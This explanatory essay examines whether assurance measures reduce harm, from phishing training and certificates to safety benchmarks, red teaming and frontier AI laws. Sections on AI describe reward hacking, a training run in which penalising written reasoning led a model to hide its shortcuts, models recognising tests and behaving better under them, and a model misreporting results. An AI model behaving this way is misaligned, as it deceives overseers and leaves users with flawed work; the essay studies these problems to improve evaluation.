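Some evidence supports phishing training. Laboratory studies generally find that it helps people spot phishing, at least for a while. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found that those which spent more time on training had fewer security incidents, though they may also have spent more on other security measures. In the San Diego trial, employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but careful people may be more likely both to choose to finish an exercise and to avoid bad links.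 The trial also measured only clicks. Training might encourage people to report suspicious emails, which would help a security team even if the click rate stayed the same.

The larger randomised studies are less encouraging. In one that followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months, those who received training failed more often than those who did not. A smaller follow-up found that training helped slightly, but emails warning people of consequences if they failed again helped at least as much. Ho and colleagues therefore have good reason to doubt that training in its common form is worth the expense.

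HR Dive reports that the researchers instead recommended technical defences that protect people who click by mistake, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. However, the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that insurers and regulators often require practices such as annual training, so a company that paid for better defences would probably still have to pay for the course.

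### Safety benchmarks and general capability

AI developers also need a way to measure safety, and they often use benchmark scores. A benchmark of truthfulness or ethics helps customers compare models if it measures something beyond each model's capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks do this.

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" combined dozens of models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighting that captured most of the differences between models. It then correlated these capability scores with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks. A correlation near 1 means that a safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a general test would.

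The table shows how this works for five imaginary models and two imaginary safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for benchmark X and 1 − 84/120 = 0.3 for benchmark Y. A developer could expect to rank higher on benchmark X just by building a more capable model, but not on benchmark Y.

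Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of compute used in training. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, so better-informed models do well on it. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as advances in safety, and argued that safety research should aim at goals that can be separated from general progress.

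A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability raised the scores, because the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. But it does weaken a company's claim that a higher score proves extra safety work. Such a benchmark is also a poor guide to harms that capability makes worse, since a model that knows more biology can be more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

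MASK, a benchmark that Ren and others released in 2025, tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model first answers a neutral question, which is used to establish what it believes. It then answers under pressure to say something else, for example after being given the job of defending a company. The second answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the first, so a badly informed model can still be honest. Larger models were more accurate but not reliably more honest.

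This solves the problem that *Safetywashing* identified, but Goodhart's law still applies. A developer can train a model on scenarios like those in MASK, and the model may learn to be honest only in those scenarios.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google disclosed an unusually clear case of a measure improving while the behaviour it was meant to track got worse. Developers train many models by rewarding good results on tasks. Models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that passes the grader's tests but would fail on anything else. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking, because a model that intends to take a shortcut often mentions it there.

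Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the report's figures. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

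If hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A safety team that monitored the wording alone would have reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, although it comes from comparing two runs. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

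A model's written reasoning is useful to a safety team only while nobody rewards the model for how that reasoning looks. Google has good reason to avoid rewarding this directly in training, but indirect pressure is harder to remove. If developers choose between versions of a model partly by how clean the reasoning looks, they will tend to keep the versions that write less about their shortcuts.

### Evaluation awareness

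Tests are also less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking each which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Some questions were direct, and others were indirect, such as whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

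The 12 models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means it would rate the test as more test-like in about 89 of every 100 such pairs. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

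Li and colleagues also found flaws in earlier measurements. Researchers had asked every model the same questions, although questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. They had also mixed real conversations from different companies' models. Every model that judged these conversations rated Claude's as more lifelike than the others, and this difference could change which model appeared most aware.

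A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during a task, or act on it. Some evidence on this comes from system cards. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview during the company's main set of behavioural tests and found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of those tests.

A later measure counted only cases in which the suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the results from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

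| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness, but objects that the card hardly estimates how it changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better to please the examiner, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Anthropic lists the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its risk assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

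One small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 53%, down from 57%. peralice calls the finding very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

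*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. At first, peralice found something similar. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a whole benchmark, and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also misreported some of the numbers in its solutions, and it cheated on a published coding task whose grading had a real flaw. Some of the fall in cheating may therefore reflect better recognition of traps.

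Arithmetic shows how recognition alone can improve a score. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of tasks that it thinks are real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, examiners will measure a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the next version behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a shortcut rate of 1.45%. The score will have almost halved, but customers will still get a shortcut in 10% of their tasks.

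Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. Their software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could acquire the same habit without anyone intending it. Training rewards good behaviour in artificial tasks that graders watch, and a model may learn to behave well in tasks of that kind only. (Whether a model might conceal its faults deliberately is a separate question.)

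Other research is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so one can increase without the other. But models can recognise a test without saying so, and studies of what they say will miss those cases.

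Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it would with real users. Outside examiners seldom have enough access to do this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The refusal was more useful to people relying on the evaluator than a pass would have been, because it showed that the test could not determine whether the model was aligned.

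### Red teaming without a specification

Red teaming should be harder to game than a benchmark, because testers can change their approach. But a company can count red-teaming exercises as easily as training courses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research literature and recent exercises by AI companies, and found little agreement on what counts as red teaming.

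*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* argues that outsiders learn almost nothing from "we red-teamed the model" unless the company also specifies which harms the testers were looking for and in which version of the system; who the testers were and how much time and access they had; and what follows from a finding, such as a repair or a delayed release. The paper accepts that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argues that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater. It includes a list of questions for future exercises to answer.

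Practitioners have conceded part of this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's work, acknowledges many open questions about method and a "healthy dose of skepticism" about results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that most AI exercises focus on technical flaws in the model, whereas military and computer security red teaming had examined whole plans and systems.

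Recent system cards answer the criticism fairly well on aims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on outside testing for several risks, and one on how the company judges the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

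The cards also report how Anthropic acted on its findings, and they include results that a company interested only in appearances would have left out. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. After recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its usual additional safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

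Methods are harder to judge. Both cards state that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the value of that result depends on how hard people looked. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a 1% success rate would produce 300 failures in a row about one time in twenty. Attackers who learn from their failures would do better than this. For a reader, the number of attempts, the skill of the testers and the access they had are therefore as important as the result.

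The thresholds can also be vague in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that the card did not make clear what result would have changed the decision. In an expert trial, no report that teams produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Without a stated limit, a reader cannot tell how close these results were to CB-2.

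Anthropic could publish an exact number, but Goodhart's law would apply to that too. The card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development because of AI. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a limit, a company that wants to stay below the limit can probably find a reasonable method that gives a low enough number. A limit based on judgement is harder to game this way, but outsiders have to trust the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

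## Certificates as legal protection

A certificate can be worth paying for even when it is weak evidence of security, because it can affect who pays after a failure. A company that followed a recognised standard is often harder to sue, and some contracts and laws make this protection explicit.

### The bank, the vendor and the certifier

*Assurance and Sustainability* explains the legal protection with an imaginary case. Alice's company sells a security product to Bob's bank, and Charlie certifies it. Dorothy, a customer of the bank, then defrauds another customer, Eve, and disappears. Eve sues the bank for her money. Bob argues that the bank was not negligent because it followed industry standards, and Charlie's approval strengthens the argument. Anderson concludes that Charlie is less a technical authority than a "liability shield".

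This legal protection affects which improvements the bank will pay for. Suppose that fraud through Alice's product costs customers $50,000 a year on average, and that an improvement costing $20,000 a year would cut the losses to $10,000. If the bank has to refund its customers, the improvement saves it $40,000, so it will pay. If the bank can use the certificate to defeat nine claims out of ten, the improvement saves it only $4,000, so it won't pay, even though customers would save the other $36,000. Alice then has no reason to make the improvement unless Charlie requires it, and Charlie competes with other certifiers for Alice's business.

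In September 1992 John Munden, a police constable in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax Building Society about six withdrawals, worth £460 in total, that he did not recall making. The Halifax had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception, and a court convicted him in February 1994. Just before the appeal, the prosecution produced a report in which the Halifax's auditors claimed that its system was secure. The defence asked for its own expert to have equal access, but the Halifax refused. The court then excluded all the Halifax's computer evidence, and the case collapsed. The auditors' report might well have helped to uphold the conviction if the court had not insisted that the defence be able to check it.

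Following industry practice is not always a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Companies that want more certainty therefore seek protection in contracts or statutes.

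### How card rules shift losses

In American card payments, federal law and the card networks' rules determine who pays for fraud. Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* that federal law limits a credit card holder's loss from fraud to $50, and that the networks usually waive even that. When Douglass wrote in 2009, the networks' rules generally made the issuing bank pay for fraud in shops and the merchant pay for fraud online.

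Douglass argued that this left both sides with poor incentives. A shop that swiped a card and got a signature gained little from checking the card carefully. Issuing banks could have pushed their customers to use a password for online purchases, but liability for those purchases would then have moved from the merchant to the bank.

PCI DSS, the payment card standard, affects who pays when thieves steal card data from a merchant. Cannon and McCormack (2009), in *The Currency of Progress?*, describe how the charges reach merchants, who have no direct contract with Visa or Mastercard:

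1. The card network fines the bank that handles the merchant's payments. Visa's fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation within 12 months, up to $100,000 for a second and whatever Visa chose after that.
2. The merchant's contract with the bank lets the bank recover the fine.
3. The bank can take the money out of the merchant's card receipts before paying them over.

Visa could waive the fine if it found no evidence of a violation. But the merchant had to show that it had been fully compliant at all times, including during the breach, and investigators nearly always find some lapse afterwards. Cannon and McCormack, who write from the merchants' side, argued that the fines were unenforceable because contract law does not let private parties punish each other.

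Merchants could also have to pay for other banks' losses. InfoLawGroup's *VISA Phases Out the Account Data Compromise Recovery (ADCR) Process* (2013) describes rules, introduced in 2012, that let Visa recover the cost of fraud and replacement cards if a PCI DSS violation "could have allowed" the theft. On their face, the rules did not require proof that the violation had let the thieves in. They applied only to breaches that put at least 15,000 cards at risk and cost the issuing banks at least $150,000. The charge for expenses such as replacing cards rose from $1 to $2.50 a card, so a breach of a million cards would cost $2.5 million before counting fraud losses.

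Two lawsuits suggest that the wording of merchants' contracts protected them more than compliance did. Criminals broke into the retailer Genesco's network and allegedly stole card data for a year, starting in December 2009. Visa charged Genesco's banks in January 2013, and the banks then took $12 million and $1.3 million from Genesco's accounts, according to eWeek. Genesco sued Visa, saying that it had complied with PCI DSS throughout, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Genesco wins one, loses one* (2013).

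Spec's, a Texas retailer, had not complied with the standard when attackers broke into its network in 2012 and 2013. Its payment processor, First Data, withheld money to cover the card networks' charges. In June 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for Spec's, according to Haynes and Boone (2019), the law firm that represented it. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* explains that the contract left First Data responsible for indirect losses, and that the court counted the charges as indirect because the networks had so much discretion over them.

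Anderson writes that the card networks set up PCI to take over Charlie's role, and that its standards protect banks more than merchants. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* defends private rules because no public body is likely to know enough to design better ones. In *Private Disordering*, Levitin (2011) instead wanted regulators to coordinate card security under a system that represents everyone involved. The networks probably know the most about fraud, but this gives them no reason to divide the losses fairly with merchants, who can hardly refuse to take cards. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) still requires anyone who handles card data to keep complying with every PCI DSS requirement.

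### Safe harbours in Nevada and Ohio

A safe harbour is a law that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Nevada passed one for PCI DSS in 2009, and it took effect in January 2010. A company that complied with the latest version of the standard was not liable for damages from a breach unless it had been grossly negligent or had intended the harm.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers broader protection. A company sued over a data breach can defend itself by proving that it created, maintained and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the law lists six such frameworks, three of them from NIST, the US standards agency. The defence covers claims such as negligence, but not breach of contract. The company doesn't need a certificate, but it has to persuade a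 court after the breach that its programme was good enough.

The main argument for such laws is certainty. Without them, a small company has to guess what a judge will later consider reasonable security. A list of accepted frameworks gives it a target, and the promise of protection may persuade it to do work it would otherwise put off. Protection can also make a company less afraid to write down its weaknesses, because the written record is less likely to make it lose a lawsuit.

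Choi doubts that NIST's frameworks can provide this certainty. NIST avoids concrete measures of success in them and allows a wide range of practices, so two companies can follow the same framework and protect themselves very differently. Choi traces this to NIST's earlier attempts to write real standards for software. A 1965 law required the agency to develop them for federal computing. Over the next decade it spent almost four-fifths of the programme's direct funding on this and published 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards and regional codes. A new standard took about three years to develop, or five if NIST worked with an industry group. NIST published 97 more in the following decade but has since withdrawn nearly all of its federal computing standards.

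Choi concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software. If so, an Ohio court still has to decide what "reasonably conforms" means for each company, which is much like deciding what reasonable security means. The law would then give companies less certainty than it appears to, while making it harder for victims to recover their losses.

Connecticut passed a milder version in 2021. It protects companies that follow a recognised framework from punitive damages only, the extra sums a court awards to punish a defendant. Victims can still recover their losses. This seems a better arrangement, because companies still have a financial reason to prevent breaches that their framework does not address.

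### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and is enforced by DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection agency. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before using it, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

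Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

The law also gives employers a lot of freedom to decide that it does not apply. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software on similar candidates and have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently.

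For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, may have sent notices directly to applicants, or may have decided that the law did not cover their tool. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about lower-paid work.

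The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed to meet that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had removed a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

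An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit would give the other side evidence. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal safe harbour protects employers who publish. The incentive to hide bad results is a stronger argument for a safe harbour than the one about certainty, because the public learns little from audits if employers publish only the good ones. But complete protection would be unfair to applicants the tool wrongly rejected. A law could instead protect employers from penalties if they publish a bad result and fix the tool quickly, while still letting applicants claim their losses.

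New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same material. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

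DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Job applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, since they can't see how an employer uses its software. The 17 violations are potential, not proven, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the agency's reviews were superficial. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

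The law remains in force, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still advising employers about it in August. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees. That research may help show whether the law has reduced discrimination, which can't be determined from the published audits.

### What the law makes frontier AI companies show

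Laws on frontier AI mostly define which developers they cover by computing power and revenue, so a company has less room to decide that it is exempt than it does under Local Law 144. They still leave companies considerable freedom over what to promise and how to test it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties under the AI Act |
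| What companies must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Who can check | The state's Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
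| Protection from lawsuits by victims | None | None | None |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

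No outsider has to verify these documents. An earlier version of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The Attorney General can sue a company for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but a company that truthfully reports an easy test is much safer from a lawsuit.

SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. A company that writes its own framework can also argue about what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could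 also act on their own for long periods.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, it takes effect in January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The state agreed to bring the law close to California's, but companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that the office will need staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the New York or California law could end up in court.

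The EU's code of practice asks for more than the American laws. Signatories must send the AI Office a detailed report on a model before releasing it in Europe. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

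Companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when setting fines. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, may show how much signing protects them in practice.

The code doesn't protect companies from claims by people who suffer harm. New EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its maker broke mandatory safety rules, but following the rules does not prove that a product was safe. Companies therefore have a legal reason to comply and also a reason to fix dangers that the rules overlook.

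### Proposals to protect certified developers

Some proposals would go further and protect AI developers from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. The bill did not pass that year.

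Its supporters, including the non-profit organisation Fathom, argued that private experts could update safety standards faster than legislators, and that developers would accept stricter oversight in return for legal certainty. Courts also act only after somebody has suffered harm, and for the worst harms, even a successful lawsuit may recover only part of the damage. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a quarter, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it take the full risk into account. This is a good argument for checking models before release, but a weaker one for protecting the developer from lawsuits afterwards, since the threat of losing $500 billion would still discourage some risk-taking.

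Critics of the approach can point to Anderson's example. A developer would choose among competing certifiers, and the certificate would be valuable mainly for its legal effect, even if customers didn't trust it. This would weaken the usual limit on lenient certifiers, which is that nobody trusts their approval. The Attorney General could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but the European security laboratories that faced the same threat under ITSEC never lost theirs.

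Other bills would protect developers who publish certain documents, without requiring a certificate. The RISE Act, which US senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, covers mistakes that AI tools make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. Developers would be immune from many claims if they published a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, unless they had been reckless or worse. Lummis argued that professionals who know what a tool can do should remain responsible for how they use it. This makes some sense when a doctor can check a diagnosis, but less when the tool has a hidden flaw that no user could find.

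An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield frontier AI developers from liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in 2026 as a way to reduce serious risks without keeping the technology from people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law should hold companies accountable rather than excuse them from liability.

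Of these proposals, the Illinois bill gives developers the most protection for the least outside scrutiny. A developer that was careless but not reckless could publish an accurate report on inadequate tests and leave the victims of a disaster to bear the losses. SB 813 at least required someone other than the developer to examine the model. Its certifiers would have had more reason to be strict if developers had also needed insurance against harm from their models, because insurers that had to pay victims would want reliable certificates.

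## Evidence that certification reduces harm

Some certified organisations suffer fewer security incidents than others, and a few studies suggest that good examinations cause part of the difference. Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that almost all large breaches happen at firms with ISO 27001 certificates. That doesn't settle whether certificates help, because the remark leaves out how many large firms hold one. Anderson does give a plausible reason why they might not help, which is that auditors have to rely on what firms tell them, and a firm that doesn't know how to protect its systems will claim to have a great process.

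### Breaches at certified firms

Suppose that 90 of every 100 large firms hold a certificate, and that it halves a firm's yearly risk of a serious breach from 10% to 5%. The 90 certified firms would have 4.5 breaches a year on average, and the other 10 would have 1. Certified firms would therefore account for

4.5 / (4.5 + 1) ≈ 82%

of all breaches, even though the certificate had prevented half of the breaches they would otherwise have had.

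The calculation also works in reverse. If a share *c* of firms hold certificates and a share *s* of breaches happen at those firms, the risk at a certified firm divided by the risk at an uncertified one is

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Suppose "almost all" means that 95% of breaches occur at certified firms. If 90% of large firms hold certificates, certified firms are about twice as likely as the rest to suffer a breach. If 95% hold them, the risks are equal, and if 98% do, certified firms have 61% less risk. Anderson doesn't give the share of large firms that hold certificates, and a difference of a few percentage points in that share can change whether the remark supports or undermines the case for certification.

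The share of breaches that happen at certified companies varies between schemes. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies had an audit from the SOC family, which includes SOC 2. If those audits halved the risk of a breach, only about 17% of breaches would happen at companies that had one.

A fair test would compare breach rates at certified and uncertified firms of similar size, in similar industries, with similar data to steal. It would also account for the possibility that certified firms notice more of their breaches, which could make them look worse. Ideally, something other than a firm's own caution would determine whether it was certified. Research on ISO 27001 rarely comes close to meeting these conditions. For example, *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) tests whether share prices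 react when companies become certified, which depends on investors' beliefs about security.

### Cyber Essentials

The best case for a basic checklist is Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014. It requires five controls:

- Firewalls that block unauthorised connections to and from a private network.
- Secure configuration, which means setting up each system with only the features the organisation needs.
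- Access control, so that people can reach only the systems they should.
- Protection against malware, kept up to date.
- Patch management, which means using supported software and installing its security updates.

According to Anne W (2024), who runs industry assurance at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the scheme's designers chose its five controls by analysing real attacks, each of which at least one control would have stopped. For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also checks a sample of the organisation's systems.

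Anderson thought ISO 27001 was poor value for a small business, which might pay tens of thousands of pounds for it, whereas the basic Cyber Essentials certificate cost £300 in 2020. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports that 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates were issued in the year to March 2025.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, was the first study to evaluate whether the controls work. The researchers drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 that a public database had listed over two years. They studied four small or medium-sized British firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel. They used interviews and reviews of each network to work out which vulnerabilities applied to which firm. Two researchers then independently judged whether the five controls would stop an attacker from exploiting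 each vulnerability.

Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully deal with 95 (69.3%), partly deal with 40 (29.2%) and do nothing about 2 (1.5%). Of the 40 partial cases, 38 depended on a software maker releasing a patch. Patch management contributed to more of the successes than any other control.

The study covers only remote attacks with commonly available tools. It leaves out phishing, dishonest staff and attackers who target a particular firm, and it assumes that firms apply the controls almost perfectly. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) adds that real attackers don't pick vulnerabilities at random, and that only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. (The review wrongly calls the four firms hypothetical. They were real, although the attacks were not.)

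The British government has used the study less carefully. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned, states that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. That figure matches the study's results only if partial mitigation counts as full mitigation. It would be more accurate to say that the controls mitigate about two-thirds of these vulnerabilities, and most of the rest once a patch exists, which is still impressive for a certification that costs £300.

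### Insurance claims

The NCSC's 2023 review reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy. The ministry's evaluation, published in October 2024, repeated this figure, but a minister's speech the same day, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, put the reduction at 92%. If uncertified organisations made 100 claims, a similar number of certified ones would make 20 under the first figure and 8 under the second.

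The minister said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme works. A gap in claims can't prove this, because careful organisations may be both more likely to get certified and less likely to suffer an attack. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect at all. If 90% of certified firms and 10% of uncertified firms are careful, the claim rates are

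Certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

Uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

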